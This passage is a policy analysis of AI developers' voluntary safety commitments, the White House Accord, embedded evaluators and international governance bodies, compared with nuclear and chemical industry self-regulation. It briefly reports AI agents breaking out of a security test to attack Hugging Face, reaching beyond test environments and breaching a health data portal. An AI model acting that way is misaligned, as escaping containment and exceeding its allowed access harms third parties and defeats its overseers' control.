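Responsible Care introduced outside audits without a measurable benefit, so audits alone do not explain why some of these bodies worked better than others. Whether a company can escape the consequences by resigning seems to matter more. A nuclear operator that left INPO would still need insurance and the NRC's permission to run its plants, and a chemical distributor would still need suppliers. A chemical manufacturer that left Responsible Care lost only its membership of a trade association, although it still had to obey environmental law. What inspectors examine also matters, and INPO's teams learn more by watching how people run a plant than they would by checking that the right procedures exist.

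Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster involving one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all. They therefore have a shared reputation to protect, and a small group can watch its members more closely than an association of 160 chemical companies can.

AI developers would find it harder to inspect one another than nuclear companies did because they have more secrets to protect. When the nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, most sold electricity in separate territories at prices that regulators set, so they lost little by teaching one another. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers watch its training runs might reveal methods that took years to develop. It could use independent auditors instead, as several developers have promised to do, but an auditor may know less about the newest methods than a competitor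 would.

AI developers may also gain far more from being first than nuclear companies did. Suppose that in the earlier label example, breaking the rules gave a company a lead worth 20 units. The company would then break them even if auditors always caught it and took away its label. Nuclear companies could not win the whole national electricity market by skipping precautions, so a poor grade or a higher insurance bill was more likely to change their behaviour.

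Some harm from AI will be difficult to trace to one company. Everyone knew which reactor had melted at Three Mile Island, but a criminal might use several companies' models to prepare an attack, and investigators might never learn which models contributed. If Responsible Care did reduce accidents but not emissions, an AI body might likewise be better at preventing conspicuous failures than harm that nobody can trace to a company.

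Competition law also limits the pressure that rivals can put on one another. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, former FTC chairman Pitofsky warns that courts will not accept self-regulation that aims to exclude innovative rivals or enforce a plain agreement to restrict competition. He also argues that outdated readings of the law should not block well-intended efforts. AI developers would probably find a shared safety test easier to defend than an agreement to delay their products.

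## AI developers' joint commitments

AI developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, mostly at the request of governments. The later promises are more specific than the early ones, but each company still decides most of what it must do to keep them.

### Who promised what, 2023 to 2025

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Their promises included letting outsiders test new models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model weights from theft, and publishing each major model's capabilities and limitations. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best models of mid-2023.

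Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on safety testing and helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Unlike the nuclear industry's institute, the Forum does not inspect or grade its members. It can therefore help companies that want to test their models properly, but has little power to make others do so.

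At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting its own thresholds for intolerable risk. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the others, particularly the one on copyright. Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond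 the Act.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |

The EU code differs from the other three because it is backed by a law, the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Following the code gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show compliance by other means. The code's legal backing may explain why Meta was more willing to sign the White House Accord, which contains similar-sounding duties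 but has no regulator to interpret them.

### Scoring the companies' compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' disclosures about their conduct against a rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

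A company with a low score on this measure may guard its weights poorly, or it may guard them well without saying so. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a company that disclosed nothing would score zero however good its security was. It might have good reason to disclose nothing, since a description of its defences could help a thief. That reason does not excuse a low score on the promise to publish reports on new models, because a company that does not publish them has broken the promise.

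The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed, twelve had published a framework by the end of 2025, some of them late. xAI released a draft in February 2025, said a final version would follow within three months, and published it in August. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

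Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks did not specify the level of capability at which the company would pause development. Without that level, the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold means little. The study scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and its use of standards from aviation and nuclear power is open to dispute because AI is so new, but neither limitation changes this finding.

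Companies can also disagree with their critics about when a duty begins. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety information until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the March release experimental, so by its own interpretation the safety information was not yet due.

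The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers. In December 2025 the best overall grade was C+, and no company did better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The panel grades companies against its own idea of good practice, so a company could keep all its promises and still get low grades.

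### Permission to follow a rival down

Several companies' safety policies allow them to relax their commitments depending on what competitors do. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's earlier policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without such safeguards.

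Companies include these clauses because they fear being the only one to hold back, which is the second motive to race in the earlier payoff table. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a company that withholds its own loses customers and prevents little harm. A conditional promise may also be the strictest one a company is willing to make.

Clauses that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival does so spread one company's failure to the others. Suppose six developers have such clauses, and each has a 10% chance of weakening its safeguards for reasons of its own. Each developer then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of its five rivals will do so. Once a second company has weakened its safeguards, the remaining four can point to two precedents. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows this spread, but requires very little if the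 rival has almost no safeguards. The clauses also do not punish anyone, as reciprocity would. A reckless developer may mind its competitors becoming less careful only because it also makes them faster.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. In place of the pause, the company promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

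Anthropic's argument is consistent with the race models described earlier, but it is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, under which a company that cannot control a model's risks does not build it, whatever its rivals do. The change also shows how little protection a company's own policy offers, since Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone else's consent. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi about the company's critics, includes a list of grievances compiled by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, among them the dropped pause commitment. Amodei answered with his own list, which included a delay to the release of the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Both lists are accurate but incomplete, since Anthropic accepts some commercial losses for safety but chooses which ones and when.

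### From the July letter to embedded evaluators

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, broke out of a security test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Later that month employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). They asked the American government, not their employers, for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Some coverage simplified this request, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which described them as urging the government to slow development so that safety could catch up.

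On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of development together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction, while Altman went further and pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms.

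An embedded evaluator works inside the company. Amodei proposed giving evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops so that they could watch a model during training and notice problems that nobody had written up, whereas an ordinary auditor usually sees what the company prepares for the visit. INPO's inspectors work in a similar way at nuclear plants. Embedded evaluators could also see whether a company was quietly ignoring its own rules, which is otherwise very hard for an outsider to discover.

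Both companies have delivered part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) states that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but judges that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised. The obstacle is intellectual property, because even a company with no scandal to conceal has training methods it wants to hide from competitors, and screening an outsider's access to them is expensive and tedious. This is one critic's judgement, and the evaluators are better placed to say how much they can see.

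The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Amodei had named METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, as the kind of evaluator he had in mind. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The American Conservative's opinion article *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* traces some of METR's money to a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, but acknowledges that METR claims to take none from AI companies. It also puts Anthropic's contract with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, at $1 billion over five years.

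A firm paid that much has an obvious reason to keep the client. METR's problem is different, because people who worry about AI disasters fund much of the research on them and also invest in or work for the companies. Such suspicion is hard to remove while the company picks the evaluator. A government or a common fund could choose instead, but neither the September pledges nor the agreement that followed them provided for this.

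### The White House Accord and its dates

Two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
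- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The design has some merit. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment, so the reference to hacking addressed a problem that had already occurred. A board committee also makes it harder for senior managers to claim ignorance. But each layer of oversight belongs to the company or works for it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things. The signatories set no penalty for a breach.

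According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, though both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The accord's wording is a little firmer than its critics acknowledged. The former CFIUS negotiator quoted earlier objected that the signatories only "believe" companies "should" adopt the controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That sentence states the companies' own intentions and would be false for a company that never hired an auditor, but it sets no deadline.

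Dates came on 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. CNA lists what the White House announced:

| Due | What the companies said they would do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Whether the company names an auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Whether it publishes one |
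| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Little, unless it publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it |

None of these deadlines had arrived when the officials announced them, so no company had yet met or missed one. Since the list includes a date for hiring auditors, at least some companies had probably not hired them in the first two months after signing. The last item is weaker than the others because a company that only aims to hold a meeting can fail to hold it without breaking its commitment.

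The Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind the meeting, has few visible ways to pressure companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the body, which Trump announced on 4 October, as coordinating federal policy and writing a report within 120 days. That report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the accord's last deadline, so officials could use it to record who had complied. Naming a company that had failed to comply would embarrass it somewhat, but the administration would also have to admit that its own agreement was not working.

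### Pressure from outside

The FTC's power to act against misleading promises, described earlier, works best on specific, dated statements, and the December announcement contained more of these than the accord did. If a company told customers in January that an independent auditor monitors its models, but had not hired one, the FTC would have a conventional case. It would have no case over a pledge worded as "aim to", and probably none over an auditor who saw too little, unless the company had described the audit in detail. The FTC might also be unwilling to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps to run the administration's cooperative arrangement with the companies that made the promises.

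State laws go further than voluntary commitments because they can make a company's own policy legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have passed related laws, and the Illinois law includes safety audits.

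A law of this kind gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to satisfy SB 53 alongside its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin criticizes the framework as weaker, with no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. Google similarly retreated from the European disinformation code just before auditors began to examine compliance. The fine is also small. If The American Conservative's figure is right, Anthropic pays a single evaluator about $200 million a year, so a $1 million penalty would hurt it mainly through bad publicity.

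Investors are a newer source of pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and securities law now exposes it to lawsuits if it misleads shareholders about risks that matter to the share price. A false claim about safety audits could be grounds for such a lawsuit. Crowell & Moring note that an advisory committee has recommended that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. Shareholders can also discourage caution, because a company that delays a product to make it safer may disappoint them. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day it confirmed that it had delayed its next model. They had fallen the week before, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how patient investors will be.

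Competition law limits how far the companies can rely on one another. An agreement to release models more slowly would be harder to defend than a shared safety test, and injured customers could sue for triple damages. Encouragement from the White House would not normally protect the companies, because only Congress can grant an exemption. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, and the companies' promise in the accord to meet regularly may raise further concerns. By November, lawyers were publishing practical guidance on the risk, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

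Amodei's September essay acknowledged the problem and suggested that the government mediate such discussions, or at least enable them. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that they needed antitrust law suspended to form a cartel. Each company may legally slow down alone, though the race models predict that few will. A joint promise to slow down might be easier to keep, but it could expose them to antitrust litigation.

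### What the companies did alone in the autumn

Despite these incentives, the two leading developers slowed down. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic could extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the delay.

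OpenAI and Anthropic each had reasons to pause that did not depend on what the other did. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents more than once. Anthropic attributed its own delay to caution, not to an incident, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, but it had disclosed security failures of its own that summer and was preparing to sell shares. These reasons are a simpler explanation than reciprocity, in which one company's pause made it easier for the other to pause, and neither company has described the pauses as reciprocal.

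Anthropic also began a trial that gives an unusually direct measure of how far a company will go by itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make the next generation more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build its successor. Safety and security research can continue during that time. In the same announcement, Amodei asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. The voluntary wait is therefore 16% to 23% as long as the one he would accept if his rivals had to observe it too. The gap is roughly the size one would expect from the free-rider problem, though some of it may reflect the caution of a first trial.

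### The argument over self-policing

Amodei made his request to Congress in his second essay, published on 30 November. He proposed that the law require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Authorities could block the training or release of a model that fell short. His main argument concerned the companies that would not volunteer. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He added that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

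Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo within hours. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, which society could relax as safety methods improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman favoured defining the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, supplemented by other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports admissions that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had carried a "real competitive cost".

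The first admission describes an assurance problem and the second a prisoners' dilemma. Better information would help with the first, and OpenAI promised to provide some by publishing its perplexity results over time, although these are commercially sensitive. More cautious developers would still be at a disadvantage even if every company knew exactly what the others were doing. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the memo proposes shared standards that avoid this disadvantage. Amodei's proposal is clearer about who would impose them. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact.

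Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb and a small one cannot. He had made the charge before. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes him in August comparing an earlier scheme to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expected approvals to delay models while China moved ahead.

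Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. How much this matters depends on which developers the law covers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published in June, which would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a law would mostly exclude the small custom models that Sacks said the plan would burden. The burden would be heaviest for a company just over the threshold, which could be the kind of challenger that the leading companies fear. Anthropic also wants to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on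 capability, which could bring in smaller developers.

A company that believed in the danger and one that wanted to hold back its competitors could both ask for this law, so Anthropic's interest in the outcome does not show that its argument is wrong. The details of what it asks for are more informative. A company seeking capture would presumably want federal law to override stricter state rules and shield it from lawsuits. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic earlier in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law, which supports Sacks. In the November essay, however, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Townhall had complained in September that his first essay ignored liability, which grows with the damage a product does and so weighs less on small companies.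 Amodei now accepts liability but thinks it cannot ensure safety without regulation.

There is a reasonable case for self-policing, since companies understand their models better than any agency does and can change a test in a week. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei describes how good practice can spread without law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This "race to the top" is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a few thousand researchers. However, the evidence for it is Amodei's own account, and thezvi points out that applicants may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. It should work best for practices that are easy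 and visible, such as publishing a report. A company that paused development for six months might attract idealistic recruits but still fall behind its competitors.

Others think both sides ask for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that the reporting rules would restrain a company determined to evade them, since it could file a polished risk report that revealed nothing. A legal duty to report would cover developers that never volunteer, but someone would still have to judge whether their reports were honest.

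Congress may soon have to choose between passing a law and relying on the accord. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist one. Lawmakers will be drafting the bill in the same weeks that the accord's signatories have promised to show they can manage without one.

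## Governments' AI bodies and summits

Congress could turn the White House Accord into law, but no legislature can do the same for several countries. Governments that want common AI rules have to agree with one another, and since 2020 they have set up or proposed many bodies to do this.

| Body | Members | How it decides | What it can require | Main product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits, from 2023** | 28 countries and the EU at first; 88 endorsers in 2026 | Each government signs or refuses | Nothing | Declarations and a scientific report |
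| **Network of AI institutes, 2024** | Ten at launch, including the US, Britain and Japan, but not China | Agreement among the institutes | Nothing | Joint tests of models |
| **Global Partnership on AI, 2020** | 44 countries after its 2024 merger | Mostly consensus | Nothing | Expert reports |
| **G7 Hiroshima framework, 2025** | Seven governments; any developer may report | Consensus | Nothing | Companies' reports on themselves |
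| **Council of Europe convention, 2024** | Signatories include the US, Britain, the EU and Japan | Each state ratifies or not | Legal duties, once in force, for states that ratify | A treaty |
| **UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025** | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | The General Assembly can vote | Nothing | Scientific advice and meetings |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | China proposed it in 2025 | Not specified in the proposal | Not specified | – |
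| **US–China dialogue, 2026** | Two governments | Both must agree | Nothing made public | A planned channel for reporting incidents |
| **G20** | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Nothing | Principles on emerging technology |

China and the United States both belong to the forums with the widest membership, and none of these forums imposes enforceable duties on either country. The only treaty-based body in the table does not include China. Barrett's work on climate treaties would predict roughly this pattern, although several of the smaller groups without China require just as little of their members.

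### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most advanced AI models. The United States, China and India were among the countries that signed the resulting declaration. It committed them to little beyond studying the risks together, but the summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have since updated.

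At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them, and to prepare proposals for the next summit. China attended but did not sign.

Governments arrived in Paris in February 2025 without agreed thresholds. The Paris declaration was mainly about wider access to AI, its effect on jobs and its use of energy. About sixty countries, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some critics suspected Britain of following Washington. Britain denied this, and it signed separate statements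 in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability.

The United States and Britain both endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it. The declaration recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security. It also called for a shared library of testing tools and took note of a charter on access to AI, describing both as voluntary and non-binding.

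The summit series has lost substance. The number of endorsers tripled in a little over two years, but governments dropped the one task an outsider could have checked, which was setting thresholds for severe risk. The American and British refusals were more a symptom of this decline than its cause, because governments had already missed their own deadline before Vance spoke. The summits continue, and governments still agree on texts. Switzerland has agreed to host the next meeting. The decline was limited because the Bletchley summit had required very little of anyone, and its most useful product, the scientific report, has continued despite the change of emphasis.

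### The institutes that stopped saying "safety"

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and others followed. A year later, ten members launched an international network in San Francisco. The institutes test the same model and compare their results, which helps them find out when a score depends on the test rather than the model. Their early exercises showed that small differences in method, such as how testers phrased a question, could change the outcome.

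Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. That December, the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

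The American body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), it receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. Congress also provided $10 million in 2024, so its budget was already small when it was still called a safety institute.

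These changes are better described as adaptation than as hollowing out. The institutes dropped some subjects but kept testing models for the most dangerous abilities, and the narrower purpose probably helped the American institute survive a change of government. In Britain the work has become more prominent. In November 2026 the British institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it said it was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

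The lack of guaranteed access to models is a more serious weakness than the new names. The British institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* mentions reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute. If those reports are right, one of the developers most in favour of outside evaluation was able to refuse one of the world's most experienced government evaluators without legal penalty.

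### A merger into the OECD

France and Canada proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018 as a counterpart to the UN's climate panel. The United States held back at first because it feared the partnership would slow innovation, but it joined when the partnership began work in 2020 with fifteen members. The partnership's experts wrote reports and tried out practical projects, with support centres in Montreal and Paris.

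The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, already housed the partnership's secretariat. It also had its own AI principles and network of experts, so governments were paying for similar work twice. In July 2024 they merged the two programmes under the partnership's name. Members of either could take part on equal terms, which brought the total to 44 countries. This gave India and Brazil, which are not OECD members, a place in the OECD's work on AI.

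The merger was an adaptation too. The partnership ended as a separate organisation, but its members and expert groups continued within a body that has permanent staff and a regular budget. There is little sign of hollowing out, mainly because the partnership had never required much commitment from its members.

The OECD also runs the reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. In October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and sharing information about incidents. Since February 2025 companies have been able to answer a standard set of questions about how they implement the code. Twenty organisations had done so by September 2025. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them, so the framework makes it easier to compare companies' claims than their actual practices.

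### A treaty with exits built in

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report on how they do this. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

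The negotiators kept the United States and other non-European countries involved by making the convention flexible. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Each government chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or take other measures towards the same ends. A legally binding agreement can therefore require less of a frontier developer than the developer has already promised voluntarily.

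### The UN route and China's alternative

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research without recommending particular policies. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It left the chairs to summarise them, so there is no negotiated text for a government to block.

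The American government opposed the project. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel would not exist under a consensus rule, but a majority vote could not make American companies share data with it. Without their data, the experts have to rely on published research about systems that developers no longer use.

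China has supported the UN's role, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. He stressed help for developing countries, which could attract governments that doubt they will get a fair share of the technology. A body that gave its members private benefits, such as training or cheap computing power, could last a long time, as the old Swiss union did, without restraining the development of any dangerous model.

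### Washington and Beijing open a channel

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI risk under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

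The United States and China described their AI dialogue slightly differently. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese government called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue and said the exchange would be in November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting it.

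Most of what the channel needs is not yet in place. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to handle the messages. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already reported a similar case, saying that an OpenAI agent breached one of its health data portals.

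A government also has to want to use the channel. Suppose an American company's agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital. Admitting it would do the United States 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and what it reveals about the model. Staying silent would do 10 units of harm if China traced the shutdown and took it for a deliberate attack. The United States does better by reporting when it thinks the chance of this is above 20%. The channel should therefore work best for conspicuous accidents that the other side would probably trace anyway. Governments are less likely to use it to report a laboratory accident that nobody outside has noticed, though that could be the more useful warning.

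Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists sharing good practice in testing advanced models among the dialogue's aims. Afterwards, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was more cautious. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military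 systems. Neither government has explained what counts as human involvement, which could mean a commander approving a whole operation or approving each strike.

Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change of position, because on the morning of the September summit Trump had said that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

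The dialogue is too new to have stalled or lost its substance. It has survived one early strain, when the leaders met in Shenzhen even though the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips three days before. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the two countries can manage, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In Gan's model, that also makes a pause hard to sustain.

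### The Manchester Compact

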